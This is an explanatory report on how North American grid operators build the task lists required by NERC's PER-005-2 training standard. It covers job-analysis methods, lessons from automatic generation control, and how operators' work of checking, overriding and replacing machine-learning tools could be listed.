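# Reliability-related task lists for grid operators when machine-learning tools take over operator tasks

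## Grid operators, the training standard and the task list

A reliability-related task list sets out the real-time work of a North American grid operator's control room staff on which the reliability of the high-voltage grid depends. PER-005-2, a mandatory training standard of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), requires each company to draw up its own list, train its staff from it and check that each of them can do the tasks on it. If a machine-learning tool takes over the forecasting, recommending or switching that an entry describes, the company has to decide whether to keep the entry. It also has to decide whether to list checking the tool, overriding it and doing its work when it fails as separate tasks.

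### The operators and their regulators

NERC's standards apply to the Bulk Electric System (BES), North America's high-voltage transmission network and larger generators. Companies in three registered roles run it from control centers. A reliability coordinator oversees a wide area and can direct the others to act. A balancing authority keeps generation and load in balance. A transmission operator switches lines and equipment and keeps flows and voltages within limits. A company can hold more than one of these registrations.

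One company often gives an instruction that another carries out. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval* (2014), which submitted PER-005-2 to the federal regulator, cites PJM, ISO New England and the New York ISO as examples. All three are registered transmission operators, and they send their instructions to local control centers at utilities such as Consolidated Edison, which do the switching.

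A System Operator is an individual at a control center of one of the three roles who operates the BES, or directs its operation, in real time. NERC explained in the petition that it wanted the term to cover only staff with independent authority to operate the grid. Because the term covers only people, software cannot be a System Operator, however much of the operating it does.

Congress set up the present system in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) responsible for approving and enforcing reliability standards and for certifying an organization to write them. FERC certified NERC in 2006. A NERC drafting team posts a draft standard for comment, stakeholders vote on it, and NERC's board adopts it and files it with FERC. FERC can approve the standard only if it finds it just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory and in the public interest.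 An approved standard binds the users, owners and operators of the grid to whom it applies. FERC can also order NERC to produce a new or changed standard. Canadian authorities bring the standards into force separately. For example, the British Columbia copy of NERC's *Operations Personnel Training* (PER-005-2) has its own effective dates and names the provincial utilities commission as enforcer.

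The training standard goes back to the blackout of August 14, 2003. FERC approved its first version in November 2010, in an order that appears in the Federal Register (2010). FERC called it a step towards a key recommendation of the US-Canadian task force on the blackout, because it addressed a gap in emergency training for operations staff. In its justification for the rule, FERC recounted that the task force also wanted operators, their supervisors and IT support staff to learn to recognize and respond to "abnormal automation system activity". The task force asked for this training two decades ago, but PER-005-2 contains nothing so specific.

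### The software in the control room

System Operators see the grid almost entirely through the energy management system (EMS), a suite of programs. Four parts of the EMS matter for the task list.

Telemetry brings in readings of power flows, voltages and circuit breaker positions from substations and power plants every few seconds. Alarm software compares these readings with limits and alerts the operator when one goes out of range or a breaker opens unexpectedly.

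The state estimator deals with the gaps and errors in telemetry. It fits a mathematical model of the network to the measurements and calculates the most likely voltages and flows everywhere, including places with no meter.

Contingency analysis starts from that estimate and simulates the loss of one line, transformer or generator after another. The operator gets a list of the losses that would overload equipment or push voltages outside their limits.

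Automatic generation control (AGC) adjusts generators every few seconds to hold the grid's frequency and the planned exchange of power with neighboring areas. Of the four, only AGC moves equipment by itself, while the others inform an operator, who then acts.

Operators therefore already know the grid only indirectly. A System Operator who relieves an overload relies on a chain of telemetry, estimation and simulation, and has to notice when any part of it becomes unreliable. FERC recognized this in an earlier order, which NERC quotes in the petition. The order named the state estimator, contingency analysis and alarm processing as critical reliability applications, and observed that the staff who keep them running can affect the reliable operation of the grid.

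### From the list to a trained operator

PER-005-2 requires a systematic approach to training, which means the company must base its training on an analysis of the job, then deliver, evaluate and correct that training. The standard's requirements build on one another, and each refers back to the task list.

Under part 1.1 of Requirement R1, each reliability coordinator, balancing authority and transmission operator must first create a list of "company-specific Real-time reliability-related tasks", using its own methodology, which it must define and document. Because the list must be company-specific, a company cannot copy an industry template without regard to its own network and procedures. The word "Real-time" was added in this second version of the standard to clarify which tasks count.

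Part 1.1.1 requires the company to review the list each calendar year and update it if necessary. Part 1.2 requires training materials based on the list. NERC explains in the petition that this means materials for the company's own tasks "rather than some generic training materials". Part 1.3 requires the company to deliver the training. Part 1.4 requires it to evaluate the whole program each year and make any changes the evaluation shows are necessary.

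Under Requirement R3, the company must verify, at least once, that each System Operator can perform each listed task he or she is assigned. When a task is added or modified, the company has six months to verify that each operator can perform it. Requiring only one verification is a low bar, since an operator who showed in 2017 that he could do a task may never have to show it again if the task stays the same. Refresher training is instead based on FERC's finding, when it approved the first version of the standard, that any systematic approach to training entails continual training, both to refresh operators' knowledge and to cover new tasks.

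Requirement R5 also requires training for Operations Support Personnel, who coordinate or assess outages for the current or next day, or calculate the operating limits that System Operators work within. They have to learn how their own work affects the tasks on the list, but not the tasks themselves. An engineer who calculates a limit, for example, should know what an operator will do with it.

The people who maintain the EMS are not in this group. FERC had asked NERC to consider including them, but NERC's drafting team decided against it based on a 2013 review of reported grid events. NERC reports that 44 of the 208 events with an assigned cause had human error or lack of training as a possible factor, and that a closer look reduced the 44 to ten. Six of the ten involved the loss of EMS or telemetry applications, and the reviewers attributed only two of those six to a lack of training. They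 thought that EMS support staff should receive training, but found too little evidence to make it mandatory. Two cases out of 208 are a weak basis for a new rule, but the count covers only reportable events from October 2010 to May 2013 and is weak evidence about tools that control rooms did not yet have. Because of NERC's decision, staff who maintain a machine-learning tool fall outside Requirement R5 unless they also coordinate outages or set limits.

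R2 places the same duties, including the task list, on transmission owners whose local control center staff can act independently. R4 requires emergency training on a simulator for companies that control facilities with an interconnection reliability operating limit (a limit whose violation could set off cascading outages), or that have protection systems or operating guides to deal with violations of such limits. R6 requires training, but no task list, for certain dispatchers at generating companies.

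### One task, followed down the chain

Each entry on the list is a task statement, which gives a condition, an action and a standard of acceptable performance. NERC prints a sample in the guidelines that accompany the training standard. The condition is a violation of a System Operating Limit, meaning that a line or other element is carrying more than the grid can safely bear. The action is to implement the correct procedure for the circumstances. The standard of performance is that loading returns to normal operating limits, which anyone can check afterwards. NERC suggests asking how timely, accurate or good the performance must be, so a company could also add a time limit.

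The following illustration takes that entry through the requirements at an invented transmission operator.

1. The company's methodology identifies relieving an overloaded line as a reliability-related task, and the entry goes on the list (part 1.1).
2. The training department works out what the task demands. An operator has to tell a real overload from a bad measurement, find the right procedure, know which generators can relieve the line and know whom to call. The trainers write a lesson and a simulator exercise in which a line goes to 108 percent of its limit (part 1.2).
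3. Every System Operator on the transmission desk takes the lesson and the exercise (part 1.3).
4. A supervisor watches each operator bring the loading down, and signs a check sheet with the name, the date and the task (R3).
5. The engineers who calculate the limit for that line learn that a limit set too high delays the operator's response, and that one set too low makes operators move generators for nothing (R5).
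6. At the end of the year the company finds that operators were slow to identify the right procedure, and changes the exercise (part 1.4).

Suppose that the same company's list has no entry for noticing that the state estimator has stopped producing a valid solution, and for running the network until the estimator works again. The standard then requires none of the six steps for that task. Trainers don't have to write material on it, supervisors don't have to watch anyone do it, and support engineers don't have to learn how their work affects it. The company may still train for it out of prudence, and a good one will. But the yearly evaluation covers a program that the company built from the list, so it is unlikely to find what the list left out.

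The list matters more now than it did under the first version of the standard, which required at least 32 hours of emergency operations training for every System Operator every 12 months. NERC removed that minimum in PER-005-2, arguing in the petition that a company's own analysis of its tasks should determine how much emergency training its operators need. This reasoning is sound if the list is complete. If an emergency task is missing, there are no longer any required hours in which an instructor might have covered it anyway.

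### What an auditor checks

Under NERC's *Draft Reliability Standard Audit Worksheet*, dated January 2014, auditors were to request the task list, the documented methodology, and evidence that the company reviewed the list each calendar year, such as a memo, meeting minutes or a dated copy of the list. They were then to check that the company had followed its own methodology in creating the list. They were also to sample training materials, attendance logs, and records showing that selected operators could perform selected tasks. Depending on the risk to the grid, an audit could leave out the requirement altogether or examine the records of every System Operator.

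NERC tells auditors not to hold a company to any specific training model. It mentions the widely used ADDIE model (analysis, design, development, implementation and evaluation), but a company may use another as long as it assesses its training needs, conducts the training and evaluates it. The company may also assign tasks to a job position and record who holds it, instead of assigning every task to each person by name.

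None of these steps has the auditor compare the list with the work done in the control room, and an auditor who samples from the list will not come across a task that was left off it. However, when auditors look for tasks added since the last list, they may draw on their own knowledge of the company's history and operations. An auditor who has read that a company installed a new tool could well ask how it affected the list, but that depends on the auditor, and the worksheet contains no question about new tools. The worksheet also has limited authority, because it is a draft from before FERC's approval and NERC warns in it that the wording of the standard decides whether a company complies.

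The yearly review requirement also allows almost two years between reviews. Auditors are to read "calendar year" as January 1 to December 31, so a company that reviews its list in January of one year and December of the next has met the requirement both times. In between, the company could start using a new tool and update its software several times.

### How the standard grades a failure

Each requirement has a violation risk factor, which rates how seriously a breach could affect the grid, and violation severity levels, which rate how far a company fell short. The risk factor is medium for R1 and high for R3. NERC's table in the standard lists these severity levels for System Operator training:

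| What the company failed to do | Severity level |
|---|---|
| Create a task list | Severe |
| Deliver training based on the list | Severe |
| Use a systematic approach to training | High |
| Base its training materials on the list | High |
| Review the list, or update it if necessary, in a calendar year | Moderate |
| Evaluate the training program in a calendar year, or make the changes identified | Moderate |
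| Verify all its staff on all their assigned tasks: 90% or more verified, but not all | Moderate |
| The same: at least 70% but under 90% verified | High |
| The same: under 70% verified | Severe |
| Verify staff on a new or modified task within six months | High |

A missing list is therefore a severe violation, and a missed review is a moderate one. The table has no line for a list that follows the methodology but omits an important task. An enforcement authority might treat a badly incomplete list as a failure to use a systematic approach or as a failure to update. The percentages for R3 count staff whom the company has verified on all their *assigned* tasks, so a company can reach 100 percent more easily if it leaves a hard task off its list.

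In the petition, NERC interprets Requirement R1 as requiring a list of all the real-time reliability-related tasks that System Operators perform, including emergency tasks. Part 1.1 does not contain the word "all", but a company would be unwise to leave tasks off its list for that reason.

### The standard in 2026

FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014) approved PER-005-2 on June 19 of that year, and the standard took effect in the United States on July 1, 2016. It is still in force in December 2026, and NERC has no revision under way. NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft of August 5, lists it among seven standards due for a ten-year review and defers all seven. NERC's reasons are that it is rebuilding its process for writing standards, that more urgent projects need the staff, and that these seven standards have not given rise to compliance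 concerns, findings from grid events, requests for interpretation or complaints from industry. The absence of such problems is decent evidence that companies find PER-005-2 workable, but weaker evidence that their task lists are keeping up with new tools, since a missing task is hard to spot in an audit and might show up only after a grid event.

A late-August list of pending standards supports this. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a briefing from the regional body that oversees compliance in Texas, includes standards with enforcement dates as far ahead as October 2029. There is no new version of PER-005 among them or among the projects then open for comment or ballot.

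The standard may change later. In the same plan, NERC expects most of its standards work over the next three years to deal with very large computing loads, cloud technology, artificial intelligence tools and the new standards process, which it expects to have fully in place in the second half of 2027. According to MRO's *NERC's MSPP Initiative Moves from Recommendation to Implementation* (2026), a note from another regional body, the task force behind the overhaul also proposed faster routes for urgent standards. PER-005-2 took three years from its first formal draft to its effective date. Even if a revision takes half that time, a company that installs a tool in 2027 will have to fit it into the current standard.

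That text does not mention machine learning or define "reliability-related task." NERC submitted Glossary definitions of System Operator and Operations Support Personnel along with the standard, but none for this term. The best clue to its breadth is the second sample task statement in the guidelines. In that example, an operator receives a tag, an electronic record of a planned transfer of power, and has to ensure that it carries all the necessary transmission rights and complies with the company's tariff and industry standards. NERC offers this as a model entry even though the operator only checks information against rules and changes nothing on the grid. Each company uses its documented methodology to separate work of this kind from work that does not belong on the list.

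## How a company derives its task list

A company can choose its own method for deriving the task list as long as it documents that method. NERC's guidelines to PER-005-2 list four references that a company can use as models, three of them federal handbooks. The most useful is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Training Program Handbook* (1994), which deals with staff at nuclear facilities. It describes job analysis, a systematic way of listing the tasks that make up a job. The handbook contains no requirements, even for the department's own contractors, but a company that follows it can readily explain to an auditor how it arrived at its list.

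### From procedures to a first inventory

Analysts first collect and read operating procedures, equipment manuals, job descriptions, safety requirements, reports of past incidents and any existing analysis of a similar job. A companion handbook, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Alternative Systematic Approaches to Training* (1995), also recommends using emergency and alarm response procedures. In a grid control room, the equivalents are switching and restoration procedures, alarm instructions, shift logs, event reports and the NERC standards that apply to the company. The analysts also watch people at work and review any records of unusually good or bad performance.

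The analysts should include experienced operators, their supervisors and people from the departments that will have to act on the results. They first take a short course in job analysis, because they usually know the job much better than they know how to analyze it.

The analysts then divide the job into duty areas, which are groups of related tasks that each make up a major part of the job. In the department's example for a reactor operator, the emergency core cooling system is a duty area, and starting the cooling pump is one of its tasks. A transmission desk might have duty areas for voltage control, equipment outages and restoration after a blackout. The analysts write a first inventory of tasks for each duty area.

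Working operators then validate the inventory. A meeting of three or four experienced operators can be enough. They check that the list includes every task they perform, describes each task accurately, and contains nothing that belongs to someone else's job. The company records who did the analysis, how they did it and what they found, and this record can serve as the documented methodology that PER-005-2 requires.

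A grid company has to adapt one step. The department's analysts list every task in a job and then choose which ones need formal training. The company must instead first choose which tasks are reliability-related. It must then verify that its operators can perform each of those tasks, including any they could have learned on the job.

### A survey or a few days around a table

In the traditional method, the company sends the inventory as a questionnaire to as many operators as it can. Operators rate each task's importance, difficulty and frequency, and add any tasks the analysts missed. Supervisors fill in the same questionnaire. The training staff average the ratings and look into large differences, for example when supervisors consider a task vital and operators do not.

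The alternative is a table-top analysis, in which a small group meets to build the list. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Table-Top Job Analysis* (1994) recommends two to six experts in the job, one supervisor, one safety specialist, and a trained facilitator who runs the session but has no say over its technical content. Instructors stay off the team because they might argue against tasks they would later have to teach. The group first agrees on the duty areas, usually eight to twelve, then brainstorms the tasks in each. After two or three days, it has a list of 50 to 200 tasks.

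A full team of eight therefore needs up to 24 working days in total, plus the facilitator's time and some weeks of planning. That is a strain on a control room that has to staff every shift in the meantime, but a survey takes longer and needs more people. A survey also suits small companies badly, because a utility with a dozen operators can't learn much from averages that it couldn't learn from a meeting of half its operators.

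A survey reaches people whom a table-top session would leave out, including those on other shifts and those who don't speak up in groups. However, most respondents will just rate the tasks they are given, and nobody is there to question a vague entry. A table-top group can discuss an entry until it is clear, but the results depend heavily on who is in the room. The group can also forget tasks. In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy, a group overlooks a critical task during brainstorming because it comes up only every three years, then finds it in a procedure. The group should therefore check its list against the written procedures, but only after it has finished brainstorming.

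The U.S. Department of Energy's handbooks differ a little on how far to trust the result. In the table-top handbook, the department describes the method as self-validating and as valid as any other. In the 1995 handbook, it concedes that more elaborate techniques may give somewhat more confidence. The second view is more believable, since a group that forgot a task while writing the list may well forget it again while reviewing the list.

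The department has found it most efficient to combine a table-top session, a document review and verification (adapting a list from a similar employer). A grid company could start from a neighboring company's list or the 2007 generic list of operator tasks, and have its own operators delete, add and rewrite entries.

### Which tasks belong on the list

Each task on the list must be reliability-related, Real-time and company-specific, and the company needs a way to decide whether each term applies in doubtful cases.

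PJM (2025) defines a reliability-related task in Manual 40, which contains the training requirements for its member utilities. A task is reliability-related if failing to perform it, or performing it improperly, could affect the reliability of the BES. The task's frequency and difficulty don't matter. This test is broad, because an analyst can connect almost any control room task to reliability, however weakly. A company could tighten the test by requiring the analyst to name the consequence, such as an overload, a voltage outside its limits or customers without power, though this requirement is not part of PJM's method.

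NERC's Glossary defines "Real-time" as present time as opposed to future time. This leaves borderline cases, since operators spend part of every shift preparing for the next few hours. The following test is also a suggestion and comes from no standard or handbook: a task is planning if it could wait for tomorrow's office staff without affecting how the grid runs during this shift. For example, when a crew asks to take a line out, modeling the effect of the outage is planning if the outage is for next month, but a Real-time task if it is for this afternoon.

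The first version of the standard, NERC's *System Personnel Training* (2009), limited the required task list to tasks "performed by its System Operators", though that requirement did not include the word "Real-time". Part 1.1 of the current version omits the phrase about System Operators, so the text no longer specifies who or what performs a listed task.

PJM uses "company-specific" for tasks that are common to most of its members but that each member performs differently, depending on its internal tools and processes. The term doesn't exclude tasks that every company has. Every transmission operator controls voltage, for example, and the task still belongs on each one's list. PJM's usage suggests another test, again not from any published source, which is whether an experienced operator from a neighboring utility would have to learn how the company does the task. If so, the entry or the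 material under it should describe the local method. In PJM's sense of the term, a new tool can change a company-specific task even when its purpose stays the same.

PJM's manual is also the most detailed regional methodology available. A subcommittee of trainers from PJM and its members reviews PJM's manuals and other material, identifies the tasks that support reliability and groups them by job. The subcommittee has done a full job analysis for two positions, generation dispatchers and transmission owner operators. A member can propose extra tasks, and then decides with PJM and the subcommittee whether they are reliability-related. Some members keep more detailed lists, which they must map to the common list without leaving gaps. Less guidance is available elsewhere. The Midwest Reliability Organization's *Application Guidance PER-005 System Personnel Training*, a slide presentation on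 the first version of the standard, carries a disclaimer that the organization does not necessarily endorse such stakeholder guidance.

PJM publishes the result of its method as the *Transmission Owner Reliability Related Task List*, last revised in June 2026. The list has 14 broad entries called terminal tasks. Nine company-specific tasks and 45 enabling objectives fall under them. An enabling objective is a smaller piece of knowledge or skill that an operator needs for the larger task.

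### How to write an entry

PJM generally writes a terminal task as a condition, an action and a criterion. NERC's sample entry on a System Operating Limit violation has the same form and has hardly changed since it appeared in NERC's *PER-005-1 Reference Document* (2007).

NERC suggests writing the criterion by asking about time, accuracy, quality or the response the operator must get from the customer. The question about customers fits a control room awkwardly, though a company could apply it to the confirmation an operator needs from a power plant or a neighboring control center. NERC joins the questions with "or", so the criterion needs to answer only one. The sample entry has a numerical criterion, since loading must return to within normal limits. The entry on electronic tags has a quality criterion, because the operator's check is either right or wrong.

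Neither sample includes a time limit, which is a serious omission for an overload because a line can carry too much current only for a limited time. A company could, for example, rewrite the entry as "Given a System Operating Limit violation, return loading to within normal limits before the time allowed for that overload runs out." An assessor with a clock and a loading display can then tell whether the operator succeeded.

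The U.S. Department of Energy prefers much shorter entries, usually no more than eight words, each with an action verb and an object. Analysts work out the conditions and standards for each task later. Either form works if an assessor can find the condition and the standard somewhere. The department's other rules are useful for both forms: an entry should contain only one task, leave out padding such as "correctly" and "efficiently", and describe something an observer could see the worker do.

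PJM's company-specific tasks often don't meet the last rule. Seven of the nine require the operator to "explain" something, such as how the company sheds load. Explaining is observable, but an operator who can explain load shedding may still be slow or clumsy at doing it, and Requirement R3 concerns the capability to perform the task.

NERC's own sample also fits poorly with the rule of one task per entry. It requires the operator to "implement the correct procedure for the circumstances", which involves choosing a procedure and then carrying it out. Combining the two works while the same person does both. But the company might install an advisory tool, which forecasts, ranks or recommends but leaves the action to the operator. If that tool picks the procedure, the operator judges a recommendation instead of choosing a procedure, but the entry is still accurate.

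### How broad an entry should be

The same problem is worse with broader entries. Suppose one transmission operator's task list includes "Maintain voltage within limits," and another's includes "Given a falling voltage, select a capacitor bank from the voltage display and switch it in before the voltage reaches its lower limit." (A capacitor bank raises the voltage nearby.) Both companies install a machine-learning tool that selects the bank.

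At the first company, the entry still describes the job, so that year's reviewer can honestly leave it unchanged. If the company does not treat the task as modified, the six-month period for verifying each operator on a modified task never starts. At the second company, the entry is now wrong, so someone has to rewrite it, and each operator assigned to the task must then show that he or she can do it in its new form.

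PJM noted in its revision history in 2016, 2021 and 2026 that a change in the wording of its list did not affect how operators complete the task. This is sensible to check, but a broad entry also allows the method to change while the wording stays the same. A reviewer who looks only at the wording will not notice that change.

Narrower entries require more verifications. With 30 operators, a list of 14 entries means 420 verifications, and a list of 150 means 4,500. A list of single steps, such as opening a display or clicking a button, would be unmanageable and would obscure what the steps are for. Henderson's *Task identification for Human Factors Safety Critical Task Analysis* describes this problem at chemical plants and similar sites in the UK, where splitting up large tasks can cause analysts to miss the critical parts.

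Under the U.S. Department of Energy's criteria, a task has a definite beginning and end, takes a short time, consists of two or more steps and results in a product, a service or a decision. "Maintain voltage" is too broad to be a task because it has no end, so by these criteria it is a duty area. Clicking a button is too narrow because it is a single step. Switching in a capacitor bank in response to falling voltage meets the criteria.

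A company can also keep its broad entries and describe the local method in entries beneath them, as PJM does. PJM's list has a broad task on supporting equipment that regulates voltage, with separate objectives under it for switching capacitors and adjusting transformers. This arrangement will reveal a change of method only if the company treats the lower entries as part of the official list and reviews them every year too.

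### What the usual methods miss when software does the work

Job analysis depends on people describing what they do. The table-top method is founded on the premise that expert workers can describe their own job better than anyone else. This works well for switching a capacitor bank, but less well for the work left to the operator when a tool selects or switches the bank.

Much of the work of overseeing a machine-learning tool is mental. An operator glances at a recommendation, compares it with what she knows about the network, finds nothing wrong and moves on, and an observer would see her do nothing. A table-top facilitator is supposed to challenge any entry that begins with "the worker must understand" by asking what the worker does with that understanding. When the tool is right, the answer is that she lets it carry on, so the group may well conclude that there is no task to list. The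 department's criteria count a decision as a result, so a careful facilitator can keep the entry by writing it as a decision to accept or reject the recommendation. But continuous watching fits the criteria badly because it has no beginning or end.

The rule about tools is another obstacle. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, using a tool is normally a means of doing a task, not a task in itself. When a mechanic adjusts a carburetor with a screwdriver, for example, only the adjustment goes on the list. A forecasting program, unlike a screwdriver, can produce a wrong answer, but a company that applied the rule mechanically would leave the program off its list, along with everything the operator does to check it.

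PJM has not followed the rule that strictly. One entry on its list is to run the company's security analysis software, which simulates the loss of equipment, and evaluate the results. Another is to judge whether data from the control systems are sound, and it includes a company-specific task to verify the data and resolve inconsistencies. These entries concern conventional software, but they show that a task list in actual use can count checking a program's output as a reliability-related task.

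Rare interventions are also easy to miss. An operator may have to switch off a tool only once in several years, and nobody in the control room may have done it yet. Checking the list against written procedures won't catch a task that has no procedure. Henderson points out that some critical tasks have none, either through oversight, because they seem too simple, or because they do not suit the format, as with day-to-day control room tasks.

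When the tool is new, there may be no experts. The U.S. Department of Energy notes this problem with newly created jobs and suggests that analysts may want to use another method. A company about to install a tool is in a similar position, since its operators are experts in the old way of working. It could invite operators from a company that already uses the tool, much as the department suggests borrowing experts from neighboring sites when a team is too small. The invited operators' experience still won't cover failures they haven't seen.

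### Starting from the accident

A company can also find tasks by starting with what could go wrong. British regulators require operators of the most hazardous industrial sites to identify the tasks in which people could start a major accident or fail to limit it. Henderson compares two ways to do this. A group can score every task on a full list for how critical it is, or it can start with the accident scenarios in the site's safety report and work back to the tasks. In the second method, the group looks at each scenario for tasks that could start the accident, tasks meant to stop it from developing, and tasks that keep the safeguards working.

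This approach suits supervisory work because it does not require anyone to have seen the task performed. For example, a transmission operator might have a tool that recommends which capacitor banks to switch, and the scenario might be a voltage collapse in a city on a hot afternoon.

| Question about the scenario | Tasks it brings up |
|---|---|
| What could an operator do, or fail to do, that would start it? | Compare the voltage readings behind a recommendation with current telemetry before acting on it |
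| What could an operator do to stop it from developing? | Select and switch capacitor banks without the tool; shed load if the voltage keeps falling |
| What keeps the safeguards working? | Confirm that the low-voltage alarms still work after a software update |

Load shedding would probably have been on the list already. The other tasks might not come up in a session about a normal day, when the readings are current, the tool is running and the alarms work.

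Grid companies can take scenarios from sources such as contingency studies, emergency plans and reports of past events, although they don't have safety reports like those of chemical plants. Several of PJM's terminal tasks already begin with conditions such as a voltage emergency, the loss of the primary control center or restoration after a blackout. A company could revisit these conditions and ask what would happen in each if the tool gave no answer, a late answer or a plausible but wrong one.

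Henderson rates the scenario method low for completeness, because the accidents in a safety report are only representative, and rates the full task list high. The scenario method rates better for linking tasks to hazards and keeping the work manageable. Henderson acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, and they come from experience with both methods rather than a controlled comparison. Henderson prefers to start from scenarios when the aim is to find the tasks that matter for major accidents, but considers a comprehensive list potentially very useful for training and competence. PER-005-2 is a training standard, so a grid company has good reason to do both. It can build its list in a table-top session and then use a set of scenarios to look for missing entries.

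Henderson also warns that people find it hard to judge how critical a task is without taking existing safeguards into account, and may therefore dismiss a dangerous task because an interlock would catch the mistake. In a control room, operators may come to regard the tool as one of those safeguards. The group doing this work should therefore go through each scenario twice, first as if the tool were absent and then as if it were present but wrong.

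## What earlier automation did to operators' task lists

Control rooms automated part of the operator's job long before machine learning. Automatic generation control (AGC) took over the constant adjustment of generators decades ago, and other automatic systems disconnect customers or generators faster than a person could react. These systems still left operators much work, as a task list in an early draft of the training standard shows. The August 2003 blackout is an example of what can happen when nobody does that kind of work.

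### The Generic Task List of 2007

In August 2007, NERC posted a draft of PER-005-1, the first version of the training standard, with a Generic Task List attached. The list has 374 entries: 69 on general control center work, 87 on transmission, 97 on generation, 60 on interchange (power exchanged between areas) and 61 on emergencies. The numbering restarts in each group, so "Generation 48" is the 48th entry on generation.

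Each company was to select every task on the list that its System Operators performed, then add any other reliability-related tasks they performed. Failing to create a company list this way would have been a severe violation.

NERC's *Consideration of Comments on 2nd Draft of System Personnel Training Standard* (2008) includes a complaint from the New York ISO that the list's entries were "redundant and poorly worded". "Manually calculate ACE as necessary" does appear twice. The Lower Colorado River Authority, a Texas utility, named a dozen transmission entries that its operators did not perform or that did not apply to it. The Ohio Valley Electric Corporation doubted that tasks such as preparing daily reports had anything to do with reliability. NERC's drafting team then removed the list and made each company responsible for its own. Companies kept that responsibility in the version NERC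 adopted in February 2009 and still have it under PER-005-2.

The Texas utility also predicted that companies free to add tasks would not do so, because they would only be making work for themselves, and that companies free to drop tasks would shorten the list. Companies have been free to do both since 2009. Unlike the adopted standard, the draft would have made a balancing authority consider whether its operators suspend AGC or control generators by hand, because both tasks were on the draft's list.

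The Generic Task List is limited as evidence because it records what a drafting team thought operators did in 2007, and it never took effect. There is also no earlier list to compare it with, so it can't show which tasks AGC removed or created. However, none of the entries these three companies singled out concerned AGC, and the AGC entries are detailed enough to show how people's work is arranged around a mature acting tool (one that carries out control actions itself).

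### What AGC calculates

AGC works from a single number, the area control error (ACE), which measures how far a balancing authority is from producing the power it owes at that moment. PS-Wiki's *Area Control Error*, a page in an online reference on power systems, quotes NERC's definition: the instantaneous difference between actual and scheduled interchange, taking into account frequency bias and meter error. The equation, which appears in NERC's *BAL-001-1*, a standard on balancing, is:

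ACE = (NIA − NIS) − 10B(FA − FS) − IME

- **NIA** is the actual net interchange, the power flowing out to neighboring areas minus the power flowing in, in megawatts (MW).
- **NIS** is the scheduled net interchange, also in MW.
- **B** is the frequency bias, which sets how much the area should help when frequency strays. It is a negative number in MW per 0.1 hertz, and the 10 converts it to MW per hertz.
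- **FA** and **FS** are the actual and scheduled frequency. The schedule is normally 60 hertz.
- **IME** is a correction for known errors in the meters on the lines to neighboring areas. It is usually close to zero.

Suppose a balancing authority has agreed to export 500 MW. Its meters show 470 MW, and it knows they read 2 MW too high. Frequency has dropped to 59.98 hertz, and the area's bias is −50 MW per 0.1 hertz.

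ACE = (470 − 500) − 10 × (−50) × (59.98 − 60.00) − 2 = −30 − 10 − 2 = −42 MW

The negative sign means the area is generating too little. AGC divides the missing 42 MW among the generators it controls, signals them to increase their output, and repeats the calculation a few seconds later. Of the 42 MW, 32 cover the area's own shortfall and 10 help restore the frequency.

Now suppose that the meter on a line carrying 100 MW out of the area sticks at zero. The measured export falls to 370 MW. The ACE arithmetic is still correct, but with this wrong input ACE falls to −142 MW, and AGC starts raising generation by 100 MW too much.

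The neighboring area may not notice either. The standard *Balancing Authority Control* (BAL-005-1), which NERC's board adopted in 2016, requires both areas to take the reading for a shared line from a common source. The neighbor's AGC would therefore make roughly the opposite error and lower its generation, so the frequency would stay near normal and would not alert either operator. An operator could still find the fault by comparing the reading with the state estimator's value for that line and then recalculating ACE on paper.

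### What AGC left to the operator

Fifteen entries on the Generic Task List deal with AGC or with the numbers it depends on.

| The operator's part | Entries |
|---|---|
| Choose the control mode | Generation 23, 47 |
| Keep the settings right (frequency bias, corrections for meter error) | Generation 17, 31 |
| Check that ACE is calculated correctly | Generation 18 |
| Find bad telemetry and metering | Generation 9, 60 |
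| Watch how generators respond and whether control meets NERC's limits | Generation 6, 22 |
| Check that AGC works on backup power | Generation 59 |
| Suspend AGC | Generation 48 |
| Calculate ACE or net interchange by hand | Generation 13; Interchange 17, 34 |
| Control generation manually after a component of AGC fails | Generation 57 |

In these entries, the operator sets up, checks, stops and replaces AGC, but none describes what AGC itself does every few seconds. The operator also remains responsible for the result, because task Generation 16 is to ensure that the balancing authority meets its obligation to regulate frequency, whatever means it uses.

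The choice of mode changes what AGC controls. In the normal mode, tie-line bias, AGC uses the whole equation. It can also hold interchange alone and ignore frequency, which would make ACE −32 MW in the example, or hold frequency alone, which would make it −10 MW. If a storm cuts an area off from all its neighbors, the interchange schedule no longer applies and the operator should have AGC hold frequency. Generation 23 is to stay in tie-line bias unless that would harm reliability, and AGC's calculation can't determine whether it would.

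The checking entries cover different faults. Under Generation 18, the operator checks whether the ACE calculation is correct. Under Generation 9, the operator treats odd AGC behavior as a sign of bad telemetry, as with the stuck meter. Generation 60 is an hourly comparison of metered energy totals, which can expose an error too small to notice on a display. Small errors matter because BAL-001-1 holds balancing authorities to a 12-month average that combines ACE with frequency error.

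NERC's balancing standard, BAL-005-1, allows for companies to put these checks of AGC's inputs on their operators' task lists. It requires most balancing authorities to have a process for finding and reducing errors in the data behind ACE, and the evidence it suggests for this includes "incorporation in System Operator task verification". The standard also requires quality flags that show operators when data are missing or invalid because, according to NERC, operators who doubt their data act more slowly.

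The entries on stopping and replacing AGC are rightly separate. Switching AGC off takes seconds, but controlling generation without it means repeatedly calculating the error, deciding which plants should change output, and telephoning them. An operator who is competent at switching AGC off could easily be out of practice at controlling generation without it.

Operators rarely have to control generation by hand, but companies have to expect it. BAL-005-1 requires the system that calculates ACE to be available for 99.5 percent of each year, which still allows almost 44 hours without it. If a balancing authority can't calculate ACE for more than 30 minutes in a row, it has to notify its reliability coordinator within 45 minutes of the start of the problem. The standard doesn't require anyone to be able to control generation by hand in the meantime, so a company that wants to be sure someone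 can has to put this on its own task list.

### Other automatic systems on the list

A special protection system detects a particular dangerous condition and responds with a preset action, such as disconnecting a generator. It must act before an operator could approve the action, so the operator's decisions come earlier. Operators must arm these systems, or verify that they are armed, to suit the state of the grid (General 62). They must also ensure that the systems are in service (General 21), respond to alarms about their status (General 23) and keep records of incorrect operations (General 35).

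The list has much less about software that only informs the operator. General 58 is to "evaluate, test, and/or confirm the accuracy of reliability assessment tools". A company could read this entry as covering contingency analysis and the state estimator, but it includes no method for confirming their accuracy and no steps to take if they are wrong.

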